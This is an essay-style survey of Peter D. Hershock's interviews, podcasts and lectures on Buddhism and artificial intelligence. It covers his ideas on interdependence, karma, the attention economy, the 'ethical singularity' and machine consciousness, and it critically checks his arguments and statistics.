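# Peter D. Hershock's interviews, podcasts and public talks on Buddhism and AI

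## Who Peter Hershock is and the ideas behind his talks

Peter D. Hershock is an American philosopher who uses Buddhist ideas to examine technology. Since about 2019 he has focused mainly on artificial intelligence. For many years he worked at the East-West Center in Honolulu, an American institution for education and research on Asia and the Pacific. University audiences, podcast listeners and Buddhist groups know him mainly for arguing that people should worry more about machines that serve their present wants too well than about machines that turn against them.

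Hershock holds a doctorate in Asian and comparative philosophy from the University of Hawai‘i, according to AI and Faith, an organisation he advises. At the East-West Center he directed the Asian Studies Development Program, which the Center says helps college teachers bring Asian cultures and societies into undergraduate courses. He also helped launch the Center's Humane AI Initiative, on the social effects and ethics of new technologies, and became its coordinator. The Buddhist magazine Tricycle, announcing a panel for March 2026, described him as the program's past director, now an adjunct senior fellow at the Center, and a co-founder of the Buddhism & AI Initiative. His interest in computers predates these posts, and the Berggruen Institute's profile, *Peter Hershock*, lists his 1999 book *Reinventing the Wheel: A Buddhist Response to the Information Age*.

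Hershock came to Buddhism through practice as well as study. In AI and Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*, he recalls growing up Catholic and being puzzled, at seven, that God was everywhere yet he could not point to God anywhere. He calls this his first koan, a Zen riddle that ordinary reasoning cannot settle. He began practising with a Korean Zen teacher in 1978, and in a published dialogue he names Seung Sahn as his first teacher.

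He traces his interest in technology to two journeys. In Bali in the mid-1980s he met children who could discuss American television shows such as *MacGyver* but did not know the Mahābhārata or the Bhagavad-gītā, the great epic and the scripture of their own Hindu tradition. He concluded that media technology was a colonizing force that took over consciousness, as earlier empires had taken land and labour. Dancers and puppeteers in Bali still perform the epics, so the story is better evidence of his motives than of the state of Balinese culture. The second journey was to China, where he spent six months as a Berggruen Fellow at Peking University in 2017–18. He watched smartphones and social media enter ordinary life there faster than he had seen before, and decided that AI was taking the rest of the world the same way. He came home thinking that we needed to "put the brakes on". He began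 writing his 2021 book during the fellowship.

### Relations before things

Buddhists of all schools teach that things are interdependent, and many explain this by saying that everything is connected. Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher who speaks from Thai Buddhism, said on The Good Robot, a podcast about technology and ethics, that people become compassionate when they see that all things are connected. Hershock, a later guest on the same podcast, goes further and denies that things exist first and connect afterwards. Hershock (2020), in *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game*, calls his reading a strong interpretation, in which relations are more basic than the things related, and individual things are abstractions from relations already under way.

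In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Peter Hershock*, an episode that seems to date from 2024, he used trade to explain the difference. The interdependence he has in mind is "constitutive", meaning that it makes the parties what they are and they cannot leave it. People suppose instead that the Chinese and American economies depend on each other only contingently, so that the two countries could decouple if they chose.

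His everyday example is the family, where nobody is a parent until there is a child. When he asks students whether parents or children come first, they find the question silly because they think the answer is obviously parents. He told The Good Robot that his two sons, then 43 and 21, each bring out a different father in him, and that he has never been quite the same person with both.

The example of the parent is a good introduction to Hershock's view, but it proves less than he wants. "Parent" is a relational word, like "neighbour" or "creditor", so nobody can be one alone, but the woman who became a parent existed before her child. Hershock would answer that she too consists of relations, with her family, her surroundings, even gravity and the sun, and that nothing would be left if you took them all away. Even if he is right, relations might be indispensable to things without being more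 basic than them. A fire needs oxygen at every moment, but we don't usually conclude that the fire is an abstraction. In the dialogue *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (Richard and Hershock, 2022), he also appeals to physics, where he sees evidence that even subatomic entities are conceptual conveniences. Some philosophers of physics agree with him, while others interpret the same physics differently.

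Much of what Hershock says about AI probably depends only on the milder claim that people's wants and habits take shape in their dealings with one another and with machines. The strong reading matters when he rejects the individual as the basic unit of ethics and when he talks about consciousness.

### Phones, and the world that phones make

Hershock also starts from relations when he talks about devices. For him, a tool is something a person can pack up, move around and judge by whether it does the job, such as a smartphone. The phone is part of a far larger arrangement, communication technology, which includes the factories, the marketing and the changed ways people get in touch with family and friends. He writes in his 2021 book, as quoted by Buddhistdoor Global, that "we do not build or use technologies, we participate in them." He compares a technology to an ecosystem. Species produce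 an ecosystem by interacting, but once it sustains itself, it limits how each of them can live.

From this he draws a point about what he calls exit rights. People can refuse to own a smartphone, but they still have to live in a society that has rearranged itself around smartphones. He told the AITEC hosts that you can no longer rent a car without one, which is an exaggeration if taken literally. But city maps and staffed counters do disappear because other people carry phones, and anyone without a phone is worse off.

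The Buddhism & AI Initiative's *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, an essay that draws on Hershock's work, applies his distinction between tools and technologies to guns. The slogan that guns don't kill people, people do, focuses attention on one user pulling one trigger and leaves out what widespread weapons do to a society. The Initiative also concedes that the boundary is soft, since a tool can become so integral to daily life that refusing it is hardly practical. It may be best to treat the two terms as different questions about the same object, such as what a phone does for its owner and how the widespread use of phones affects everyone.

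### Karma, and why some difficulties have no solution

Hershock uses "karma" to mean a pattern of cause and effect that people can observe in their own conduct, rather than the everyday idea that people get what they deserve, perhaps in another life. When people persist in certain values, intentions and actions, they bring about matching outcomes and opportunities. He gave a Harvard audience the example of marriage in *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy* (Hershock, 2020). Doing the right thing does not always change how a spouse feels. You also have to do it in the right way, with the right intention and fitting values. The opportunities include new chances to repeat a habit or change course, so karma for him runs in spirals.

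He concludes, as he told the same audience, that conflict, trouble and suffering come from karma, not from chance, natural law or divine decree. His article of the same year adds that in a karmic cosmos every experienced reality implies responsibility. This is very hard to accept as a claim about individuals, since a malnourished infant has not chosen anything. But Hershock treats responsibility as collective as well as personal, and he counts hunger among humanity's failures, so on his view the child suffers from what other people value. That is more plausible but also looser, because with enough ingenuity one can match almost any outcome to some set of values after the fact. An admirer might reply that the idea, though not a law, is still a useful reason to examine what people have been valuing before asking which part of the system failed.

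Hershock usually finds a conflict there, and here he distinguishes predicaments from problems. People have a problem when their usual means no longer achieve an end they agree on. They can say in advance what would count as a solution, then look for one. They face a predicament when their own ends conflict, so they cannot agree on what would count as a solution and a technical fix has no agreed goal. Hershock says a predicament can only be *resolved*, which takes clarity about how the conflict arose and commitment to a different set of values and intentions.

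Climate change is his usual example. He points out that humanity has understood the danger for half a century and has had the science and engineering to act. But environmental, economic, political and cultural values conflict, and nobody has been willing to compromise. The Initiative's essay illustrates the contrast with electric cars, which solve the problem of exhaust emissions but do not resolve the predicament.

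Technical advances can, however, shrink a conflict of values by making one side cheaper. Engineers have made solar panels and batteries so cheap that in many places the clean choice now also saves money. People still have to decide who should pay for what remains and what anyone should give up, and Hershock's distinction holds for those decisions. He also accepts that AI has technical problems. He told the AITEC hosts that transparency and accountability in machine learning are problems of this kind, and that people can solve them. He considers whether our data should go to enriching the already rich or to treating cancer a different sort of question.

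### The 2021 book

Most of the interviews are about *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), in which Hershock sets out Buddhist philosophy and a short history of AI before turning to the capture of attention. He argues that the greatest threat from AI is that machines will carry out human values, conflicts included, faster and on a larger scale than people ever could, rather than that they will drift away from those values. By "intelligent technology" he means the whole system of AI, big data, networks and the people whose behaviour feeds them. The system learns what each person wants and supplies it, in an economy that turns attention into revenue, until people lose the chance to make mistakes and learn from them. He calls the point of no return an ethical singularity. Better engineering will not remove the conflict, because it is among human ends. He asks instead "who do we need to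 be present as", meaning what sort of people we would have to become for these systems to do good. His answer is training in attention and an ethics that many traditions contribute to, rather than a single global code.

Someone can accept all this and still fear misaligned machines, because a system might amplify some human values and misread others. The book appeared a year before ChatGPT, so interviewers from 2023 onwards were asking Hershock to apply it to generative AI (systems that write text or make images on request), which few of its first readers had used.

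### What survives of the talks

The Harvard lecture and the Good Robot and AITEC interviews are available as full transcripts, which are the best evidence of what Hershock said and how he reasoned, but two of them contain errors. The Good Robot transcript twice has him saying that everything arises "independently", the opposite of his view and plainly a slip for "interdependently". The AITEC transcript, which seems to have been produced by software, misspells his name in more than one way and does not identify the speakers, so readers have to work out who is talking from what is said. Even an accurate transcript doesn't establish that what he said is true. At Harvard, for example, he dated Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram to 2013 or 2014.

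Edited interviews are good sources for Hershock's life story and general positions, but weaker ones for his wording. In the AI and Faith interview, Alex Sarkissian mostly paraphrases him, with a few quoted phrases. Sarkissian writes that Bali led Hershock to his "first book", on the information age, in the late 1990s, although Hershock had already published *Liberating Intimacy*, on Chinese Zen, in 1996. The dialogue with Theodoor Richard is journal prose laid out as a conversation, so it shows Hershock's considered views but not how he talks when someone surprises him.

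Other conversations are available as audio with a short written description, including AI and Faith's *Digital Dharma*, an episode of Collective Intellectualities, and a 72-minute podcast that Audible (2025) lists under the title of his book. The descriptions are useful for dating an interview and identifying its themes, but the host or publisher wrote them. The host of The Mindful Cranks (2023) gives the wrong year for ChatGPT's release.

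Event announcements are useful for dates and job titles, but they are the weakest evidence of his arguments. Hershock or an organiser writes the abstract before the talk, so it shows only what he planned to say. According to their abstracts, American University's *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?* "will bring" evolutionary theory into conversation with Buddhist accounts of consciousness, and the University of Virginia's *AI, Agency, and Alignment* will offer a "middle path" between optimists and pessimists about technology.

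## Talks from 2019 to early 2022: attention, desire and the "ethical singularity"

Hershock gave the fullest spoken version of his case in February 2020, at Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions. His book was still a draft and ChatGPT's release was almost three years away, so he had in mind the AI that ranked search results, picked advertisements and ran voice assistants like Siri and Alexa.

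Hershock began with the Cambrian explosion of 500 million years ago, when the main groups of animals appeared over perhaps 10 to 20 million years. He told the audience that a second explosion was under way, this time among machines. In his account, human intelligence, which is broad but slow, forms intentions, and machine intelligence, which is narrow but very fast, carries them out. He calls the merger of the two synthetic intelligence, and he expected it to change human society as thoroughly as animals had changed the living world. He prefers "synthetic" to "artificial" because people supply both the intentions and the data, so machine values do not compete with human ones.

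He then set superintelligence aside. He said it was prudent to think about, but nobody knew whether it was 50, 200 or 1,000 years off. Designers were promising "human-centred" AI, aligned with human values. He called this "misplaced cogency", a good response to the wrong concern, because the machines would be aligned with *current* human values. Those values have left 800 million people hungry and have not ended war or domestic violence. He thought people had ten or twenty years to discover what they were doing with AI, compared with some two centuries to discover what they were doing to the climate with fossil fuels.

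Whether "misplaced" is the right word depends on which comes first, ethical trouble or superintelligence. If the trouble comes in twenty years and superintelligence in two hundred, it makes sense to deal with the trouble first, but that order looks much less certain in 2026 than it did in 2020.

### Two attention economies

Hershock said that people have always competed for attention, and gave his own jacket as an example, since he doesn't dress like that in Hawaii. Print and broadcast companies turned this competition into a business, which he calls the attention economy 1.0. They gathered mass audiences and sold them to advertisers, who showed everyone the same ads for the same mass-produced goods. He took the logic from the economist Herbert Simon, who observed in 1971 that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention.

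The internet and the smartphone brought the attention economy 2.0, which he thinks tends towards monopoly. A network becomes more useful to each member as others join, whereas in a hierarchy such as Harvard, it matters how close you are to the provost. The biggest networks therefore keep growing and can afford to buy their rivals. Advertisers can also now address one person at a time. Users do "double duty" as consumers of targeted goods and producers of the data that companies use to improve the targeting.

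Hershock gave the example of a friend who left her wedding ring in a European hotel and talked about it with her husband in their rental car. When they went online that evening, they saw advertisements for wedding bands. Hershock took this as proof that something in the car had been listening, but he gave no evidence against other explanations, including coincidence. The story also adds little to his argument, because the searches and clicks that companies openly record are enough to support it.

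Governments are involved because companies need their permission to collect data, and governments want to use that data. Hershock compares the resulting rivalry to the Great Game, the nineteenth-century contest between empires, with consciousness rather than land as the prize. In his article of the same year, he warns against reducing this to a contest between a West that values choice and an East that values control. In both, people accept more control in exchange for easier choices, without being coerced.

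### The wanting loop

Hershock sees a circular problem in getting what we want. He argues that we can't get better at satisfying our wants unless we also get better at wanting. Wanting involves a sense that something is missing, so to keep wanting, we must ultimately not want what we get.

He told the Harvard audience that they need never again hear music they disliked, and a music service shows how the loop might run. Suppose a woman plays some quiet piano pieces late one evening. The service offers her more, she skips some and repeats others, and the next selection suits her better. But the selections improve only as long as she keeps reacting, so she has to keep asking herself whether each piece is quite right. She used to put on a record and leave it alone, but now something slightly better may be one tap away. After a year, she seldom listens to a piece to the end, even though she dislikes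 almost none of them.

In the lecture, Hershock says that these systems will make us "happy campers" who are never disappointed, but also that we will feel continual want. As the example suggests, both can be true if each song pleases her while the evening as a whole leaves her restless.

The argument is weakest where it moves from wanting better to lacking more. People can get better at wanting by learning what they like, as someone with a trained ear does, and they may then be easier to satisfy. Appetites can also return without growing, as hunger does every day. A lot depends on how the company makes its money. *Valuing Intelligence*, an undated handout for one of Hershock's talks, puts the value of Netflix's algorithm at $1 billion a year because it gets subscribers to choose a film before they lose patience, which takes about 90 seconds. In that case Netflix profits by ending the search,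 although it certainly wants the viewer back tomorrow. So the loop is a plausible guess about some services and some users, but Hershock offered no measurements of how common it is.

Hershock limits this criticism to *taṇhā*, the clinging kind of desire, which he said was the Buddha's target. A teacher who wants her students to surpass her also gets better at wanting, but she does so by learning to help more kinds of students, and that loop benefits everyone.

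Hershock's other, simpler worry was that machines would still be feeding him the values he had held at 16, when he had just turned 65. This could happen even to a contented listener, so the worry doesn't depend on the loop. It is probably the stronger of his two arguments, since most people are glad to have outgrown something they wanted at 16.

### Lost skills and the charge of Luddism

Hershock fears that smart services will spare people effort and mistakes, which help them outgrow their values. He described Viv, a voice assistant from the team behind Siri. A son could tell Viv to send his mother roses for her seventieth birthday, book the restaurant she likes and have a car collect her. Viv would identify the restaurant from his emails and her Facebook posts, so he would still have to remember her birthday but would no longer need to know where she likes to eat.

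Hershock calls this de-skilling and compares it to an unused muscle wasting away. His examples start with phone numbers and directions and go on to research, parenting and government. The comparison ignores whether the lost skill matters, and few people are worse off for having forgotten their friends' phone numbers. His social examples are better. He imagines children whose software ensures that playtime never disappoints them, and who later work in offices where a system smooths over every quarrel. They would get little practice in dealing with people whose wishes differ from their own.

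He expected this to be called "Luddite raving" and granted there might be some truth in it. He had never owned a television, and when he wanted music at home he had to get out his guitar. But he said people with his education and upbringing can make such choices far more easily than most, and a child who grows up among these systems has nothing to compare them with. Abstaining in private would therefore not be enough, and the technology itself had to change.

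That is a fair reply to anyone who tells him just to switch off his phone. It leaves open whether the gains are worth the losses, a question the original Luddites also raise. A White House report of December 2016, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, describes how English weavers smashed looms that threatened their skilled, well-paid work. Their fears came true and many crafts disappeared, but average living standards could rise. Hershock would say that this time we stand to lose the ability to judge whether the gains were worth it.

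### The ethical singularity

If people lose that ability, they reach the ethical singularity. Hershock adapted the phrase from the "technological singularity", the supposed moment when machine intelligence escapes human control. At Harvard, he explained it in two ways. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function takes an infinite value, so the ethical singularity is the point where evaluating our values becomes infinitely important. He also compared it to a black hole: past its edge, we could not change our karma, just as light could not escape.

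These two explanations don't fit together easily, because evaluating our values has no practical importance once nobody can change course. Thinking of a deadline helps, since a choice can matter more and more until time runs out. Hershock kept using both explanations, but the black hole became more prominent. In the conversation he and Richard published in 2022, Hershock defines the singularity as the collapse of the "opportunity space" for correcting our course, and still places it ten to twenty years ahead.

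The black hole comparison makes the claim too strong. People change their values because they fall ill, have children, lose a war or fall in love, and no recommendation system controls all of that. Change seems more likely to become gradually harder than to become impossible at some point. Hershock also doesn't say how anyone could tell that the point had passed, which would be hard because the people beyond it would feel very well served. Researchers could at least look for signs that it was approaching, such as heavy users of personalised services changing their tastes, friends and politics less often than light users do.

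### An ecosystem of ethics

Hershock's first remedy is to design technologies that reward concentration and sustained commitment, and that support human practices without replacing them. His article also recommends training in attention, which he calls a vaccine. Buddhists distinguish attention pulled around by surface appearances from attention that a person directs and keeps steady, and he thinks only the second kind lets people revise their own karma.

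Hershock rejects a single global code because, as he told the Harvard audience, every ethical system has blind spots and machines would spread them everywhere. He calls for an "ethical ecosystem" in which Confucian, Islamic, liberal, indigenous and other traditions correct and contribute to one another. In the article he says that a zoo has a variety of species, but he reserves the word "diversity" for an ecosystem, where the species sustain each other. Consulting a long list of stakeholders would produce only variety.

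Hershock proposes virtuosity as the ethical standard. This is his translation of the Buddhist term *kuśala*, usually translated as "skilful" or "wholesome". He thinks ethical conduct should go beyond what now counts as good, just as a great musician changes what listeners expect of a performance. He therefore objects to permanently building today's values into machines, even when those values are admirable.

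Hershock told the audience, wrongly, that species do not compete with each other, and said that anyone who had learned otherwise had gone to a bad high school. In Britain, grey squirrels have driven red squirrels out of most of their range. The mistake matters because ethical traditions can crowd each other out too, as he recognised when he warned against a market in which they compete for share. He also described the Chinese government as holding that all information belongs to the state. A liberal who believes in privacy may learn something from a defender of that view, but they would still have to decide whether phones send data to the state. Hershock relies on people to improvise an answer together, and he gives no procedure for when they fail. He also needs all of them to accept "shared flourishing" as the aim, which is itself a modest universal ethic. He could probably admit this without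 giving up anything he cares about.

### Checking his figures

Hershock likes to cite striking figures, and some of them differ from their sources. He told a Harvard audience that, according to work done under the Obama administration, AI would carry out 47% of all core job tasks by 2045. The figure comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who concluded in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at risk. The Oxford Martin School (2016) noted that the White House report cited them. TechRadar's *Almost half of all US jobs could be taken over* (2016) gives the period as the next two decades. Hershock's version replaced American jobs with all core job tasks, presented a risk as a certainty, and made the date about a decade later. His handout is closer to the source, describing tasks as "at risk" over 20 years.

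Hershock stressed that the jobs at risk included those of doctors, lawyers and professors. But slides on the National Academies site, which use Frey and Osborne's data, put the median probability of automation at 83% for jobs paying under $20 an hour and 4% for those paying over $40. AI has since moved into professional work, so Hershock's hunch has held up better than the estimate he cited for it.

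He also said that an algorithm could tell whether a person was gay or straight from a photograph and the person's data with 97% accuracy, compared with about 82% for humans. He named no study. The best-known one, Kosinski and Wang's *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, reports lower figures. With five photographs of each person, the algorithm reached 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges, who saw one photograph of each person, reached 61% and 54%. The 91% is easy to misread, because it is how often the algorithm picked correctly when shown one gay man and one straight man. In a group of 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay, 53 of the 100 men it ranked as most likely to be gay would be straight. The sample included only white Americans.

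Hershock said on the radio in 2021 that conversational robots had written 30% of the posts from either side in the 2016 and 2020 American elections. He gave no source, and a count of posts would not show how many voters changed their minds.

Hershock's main argument requires only that companies can infer a good deal from what people do online and profit by acting on it, and the lower numbers are enough to support that. The 47% figure matters more to his warning about employment, which he treated as the lesser worry.

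### The same case for other audiences

Hershock (2019) gave *Valuing Intelligence*, a 75-minute lecture at Linfield College in Oregon, a year before the Harvard lecture. In it he compared the change to the Copernican revolution, which moved humanity from the centre of the cosmos. His abstract gives more room to the benefits than the Harvard lecture does, including smart health care for the half of humanity without basic services, and ends with the hope of an ethical "re-centering of the human". Within a year he was criticising human-centred design, and by 2022 he had settled on "humane" as the alternative. He told Richard that he uses the word because human values have included genocide and nuclear arsenals, which makes AI that embodies them "a profoundly frightening prospect".

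After the book came out in 2021, Hershock made the argument on local radio. In the published highlights of Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Navigating The Ethical Perils And Promises Of Artificial Intelligence*, from May of that year, his answers don't mention karma or use any Buddhist terms. He explained how a search engine compares a user's history with other people's, proposed a week-long student boycott of social media, and chose *Her* as the film closest to real AI. In *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with the voice on his phone, which gets better at telling him what he wants to hear. Hershock asked listeners to imagine children growing up with friends like that. The film was a good choice for 2021, well before most people had had a real conversation with a machine. But the voice eventually outgrows human company and leaves, which is closer to the superintelligence story he wanted to set aside.

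He also discussed the book on the podcast Collective Intellectualities and in *Episode 674* (2021) of Bytemarks Cafe, a Honolulu technology programme. He shared the hour with the organiser of a talk for start-up founders.

That summer he joined two fellows of the Humane AI Initiative for an online panel. According to the East-West Center's *Scholars urge a “revolution in human nature”* (2021), he now described the ethical singularity as the point at which machines shape our values as well as reflecting them. If machines do shape our values, we have good reason to change the companies that run them as well as ourselves. Andre Uhl, who works on technology and climate, put less weight on controlling AI than on finding creative ways to engage with it. Emilie Parry, who supports indigenous communities' climate work, asked whether there was time to move to a more ecological way of life before climate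 change forced a correction. Time is also a problem for Hershock's view that AI will improve the world "only if we become better humans first", as he told the panel, because people rarely change that much within ten years.

The book also received a fourteen-page review from the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, *A Review of Buddhism and Intelligent Technology*, in the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics* (Hongladarom, 2022). He and Hershock later co-wrote *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending. A manifesto* with many others (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2024).

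Theodoor Richard, who uses meditation in his teaching in Taiwan, pressed Hershock harder than the radio hosts had. He mentioned a Taipei art exhibition called *You and I Don't Live on the Same Planet* and asked whether people still had any common ground. Hershock predicts both comfortable isolation and worsening conflict, which seem at odds. His reply suggests that they go together because systems that give each person more choice also deepen the divisions between people, so everyone can be comfortable at home while public life breaks down.

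Richard also asked whether the awakening that Buddhists seek is *individual*. Hershock answered that the individual is a powerful fiction that helped people escape roles others had assigned them, but that we should now give it up. He said we can still talk about individuals, just as we still talk about sunrise. He still values individuality, which he thinks people achieve by improving the relationships they are already in.

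His best argument in the conversation came when Richard quoted the economist E. F. Schumacher, who wanted schools to teach the young what to do as well as how to do it. Hershock thought this presumptuous. Past generations, he said, would have told us to burn fossil fuels for a brighter future and to educate women for the home. These examples show the danger of preserving one generation's values more clearly than the black hole does. As a model for education he proposed the Buddha, who improvised for each learner to suit that person's needs and aspirations. Companies that sell AI tutors promise something similar, and at Harvard Hershock had worried about children taught by machines that adapted to each of them. He can't be objecting to tailoring itself, because the Buddha also tailored his teaching, in order to change what his students wanted. Hershock doubts that a business that depends on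 their wants will do the same.

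## Interviews of 2023 and 2024: machine consciousness, smart services and control of data

Once chatbots were in the news, interviewers began asking Hershock about them. In 2023 Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, the hosts of The Good Robot, asked him about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had claimed the year before that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The Mindful Cranks (2023), a podcast critical of the mindfulness industry, released its conversation with him on 28 May, and the host introduced it by describing the media frenzy over ChatGPT. Hershock did not mention ChatGPT on The Good Robot or, later, on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Most of his examples still came from search, shopping and social media.

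*Explore every episode of the podcast AITEC Podcast*, a list built from Apple and Spotify data, dates the AITEC episode to 2 August 2024. Hershock's online dialogue with Pema Khandro, a lama in the Tibetan tradition, came earlier. The announcement, Ngakpa International's *Buddhism & Intelligent Technology with Peter Herschock and Pema Khandro* (2021), gives the date as 22 June 2021, seventeen months before ChatGPT's release, and says the discussion would cover whether the purpose of AI is to reduce pain and suffering.

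### Whether anybody is there

When asked about LaMDA, Hershock replied that there are several kinds of consciousness and that Lemoine had only one in mind. He was drawing on Yogācāra, an Indian Buddhist school of thought about the mind, as Chinese Buddhists came to understand it. Yogācāra thinkers count eight kinds of consciousness.

The first five consciousnesses correspond to the senses, and Hershock defines each as a relation. Visual consciousness is the "coherent differentiation" of something that sees from something seen, so it is not located inside anyone's head. The sixth, which he calls cognitive, finds correlations among the other five and makes objects out of them. For example, it combines a yellow color, a waxy feel and a sharp smell into a lemon. The seventh is self-awareness, the sense that somebody is having these experiences. Hershock did not get to the eighth, which Yogācāra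 writers call the storehouse because past actions leave traces there that shape later experience.

Lemoine was in effect claiming the seventh kind of consciousness for LaMDA. Hershock thinks machines already have the sixth. They have cameras and microphones, or "statistical sensors" that mine the internet, and they correlate this input to identify objects, desires and patterns of behaviour. But he said "there's nobody there", and compared this to sleep, when the brain goes on learning from the day although nobody is doing the learning.

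He then suggested that machines may, in effect, be dreaming, and that they are in a way "enslaved" in environments people have set up. This doesn't fit well with the comparison to dreamless sleep he had just made. Nobody is there in dreamless sleep, so a machine in that state could not be enslaved, but a dreamer can be frightened by a nightmare, so a machine that resembles one may be suffering. Whether people owe machines anything depends on which comparison is right, and Hershock left that open.

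Other Buddhists were more dismissive. Lemoine had asked LaMDA about a Zen saying on enlightenment and a broken mirror, and the chatbot answered that the mirror's breaking stands for the breaking of the self. In Lion's Roar's *What AI Means for Buddhism*, Nikki Mirghafori, a meditation teacher and AI researcher, calls LaMDA a "very, very smart parrot" that had absorbed many Buddhist books. She and Hershock agree that the fluent answer is not evidence of a self. Unlike her, he thinks a machine without a self can still be conscious.

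### The robots in the mirror

Hershock also described an experiment in China in which physically identical robots, he thought five, recognised themselves in a mirrored room. He named no paper, but his description fits an experiment that Zeng, Zhao and Bai (2018) report in *Toward Robot Self-Consciousness (II)*, though theirs used three robots. Their model was based on the primate mirror neuron system, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same.

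*BrainCog* (2022), a paper on brain-inspired software, explains the procedure. In training, each robot moves its arm at random in front of a mirror and learns how the arm's angle relates to the angle it sees. In the test, all three robots move at once. Each predicts how its own movement should look and picks the reflection closest to that prediction. If one robot raises its arm by 30 degrees while the others raise theirs by 10 and 70, it looks for the reflection with its arm at 30 degrees.

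The researchers were therefore testing whether a robot could match its own movements to a moving image. This ability is useful in robotics, but a machine can pass the test by comparing angles, without being aware of anything. In the classic version for chimpanzees, the animal finds a mark on its own face that it can see only in the mirror, without having been trained to look. Hershock asked whether the robots were self-aware or only simulating self-awareness, a question the experiment can't settle.

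### How much the definition lets in

By Hershock's account, a thermostat has at least a very simple sensory consciousness, and a doorbell with a camera and a microphone seems to have the sixth consciousness, because it can combine the sound of footsteps with a moving shape and report a visitor. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) notes that some writers use the word "sentience" for mere responsiveness, without implying experience. The paper also holds that whether something is conscious is a matter of fact, which people cannot settle by agreeing on a definition. A critic could say that Hershock has shown that machines sense and correlate things, and has then called this consciousness.

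Hershock would probably accept the doorbell, since he told The Good Robot that coherent differentiation may go all the way back to the beginning of the cosmos. His book *Consciousness Mattering* has chapters on "the sentient expansion of the cosmos" and on the coming of conscious machines. Another paper, *No Attainment, Nothing to Attain*, questions in its abstract both the reduction of mind to matter and the reduction of matter to experience. If relations come first, we can ask what relations a device takes part in and how they affect everyone involved, without having to find the point at which lifeless matter becomes aware. A chatbot that thousands of lonely people talk to every night takes part in far more relations than a doorbell does.

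This answer is coherent, but it doesn't address why LaMDA made the news. People wanted to know whether LaMDA could be hurt, and a definition so broad that it includes doorbells can't be used to answer that question.

The breadth is also awkward for a Buddhist. Simonds (2023) points out in *Expanding Sentience* that Mahāyāna Buddhists aim to free all sentient beings from suffering, so they would have to rethink their ethics and cosmology if plants, bacteria and AI were counted as sentient. Zen is a Mahāyāna school, but Hershock did not say whether a conscious machine with nobody there is one of the beings to be freed.

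### Electrodes and memory

This theory is more useful to Hershock when he talks about people. If consciousness is a relation, then the brain, body and environment are its infrastructure, much as roads are the infrastructure of travel. People walked before roads existed, but roads now limit where they go. He said on both podcasts that recommendation systems work like electrodes in that infrastructure. When a researcher makes a patient's hand rise by stimulating the brain, Hershock said, the patient will explain that he wanted to scratch. In the same way, people take full responsibility for choices that an algorithm prompted.

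Patients do not always respond like that. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield reported that when he moved patients' hands this way, they told him he had done it. But José Delgado, another pioneer of brain stimulation, had a patient who turned his head and explained that he was looking for his slippers. Hershock also claimed "much the same kind of precision" for algorithms. This is too strong, because users ignore most of what a website recommends.

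Hershock told AITEC that researchers find only a correlation between social media and teenage depression because they look for consciousness inside individual heads. But researchers can test for causation without any theory of consciousness, by asking a random half of a group to give up social media and comparing the two halves.

He made a better argument about memory, contrasting smart services, which he had accused at Harvard of de-skilling people, with intelligent human practices such as remembering. Remembering involves editing, or deciding what was important, so a person who delegates remembering to a smart service also gives up part of that decision. A musician can't improvise without remembering what the band has just played, and a marriage needs a shared history. He added that *sati*, the Buddhist term usually translated as "mindfulness", comes from a word for remembering.

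A chatbot that summarises meetings could take over such decisions. Suppose a manager stops taking notes and reads the summaries instead. They include every decision and deadline, but leave out that a colleague went quiet when his project came up. She might have written that down herself, but when he resigns a month later, she has no record of it. The loss comes from giving up her own notes, which she could have kept while using the summaries. The host of The Mindful Cranks describes Hershock's worry in similar terms, as a loss of social intelligence, open creativity and embodied presence.

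### Indulgence, abstinence and strikes

The AITEC hosts asked Hershock about digital hedonism, or taking everything these systems offer. He answered by describing the gods of Buddhist cosmology, who have all the food and entertainment they could want but cannot become enlightened, because enlightenment takes effort.

Hershock calls this digital asceticism and approves of it as a temporary fast. But just as fasting for too long kills you, he said, withdrawing for too long ends your influence on other people, including the family and friends who are still online. In parts of East Asia, he said, people will take it as a personal insult if you tell them you don't use a messaging app. He pointed out that even the Zen master Dōgen hoped to transform all of Japan from the mountains, where he had moved his monastery after city people complained that he taught women and people of different classes.

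The Buddha taught a middle way between indulgence and self-denial. Hershock thinks the whole scale from hedonist to ascetic rests on the wrong question, so he interprets the middle way as leaving that scale, not as moderate screen time. He recommends that everyone train their attention, as he had in 2020, whether by meditating, cooking or learning an instrument. He also recommends that people act together and, like hunger strikers, attach demands to what they give up.

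Hershock had proposed such a strike in 2021, when a student at American University asked what he could do. As he told it on Hawaiʻi Public Radio, the world's couple of hundred million students would leave social media for a week and tell the platforms to give 10% of their revenue to the UN's Millennium Development Goals, which the UN had replaced in 2015. By 2024 he was asking for 10% of profits, which would be only a fifth as much for a company that keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit.

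His own figures suggest that a one-week student strike would cost the platforms little. He told AITEC that about six billion people spend six hours a day on digital media. Two hundred million students are a thirtieth of those users, so their absence for a week would remove about 0.06% of the year's attention. (He also said that everyone's attention, valued at five dollars an hour, is worth $40 trillion a day, but the correct figure is $180 billion.) The strike would have to work through publicity and the threat of another strike, and Hershock admits that people would soon tire of repeating it.

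Hershock also told AI and Faith that AI systems cannot improve without people's data, and that people should use this as political leverage through "data strikes". This is most plausible for the systems he had in mind in 2020. A video app relies on data about what its users watched today, and it loses advertising money as soon as they leave. But developers train generative models largely on text and images they have already collected, which they keep even if people stop posting. They also improve these models by setting them mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can mark, with no users involved.

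People still have some leverage, because companies want fresh news, expert work and records of how people use their chatbots. Publishers, professionals and paying customers probably have the most because, unlike students who log off for a week, they can withhold something specific.

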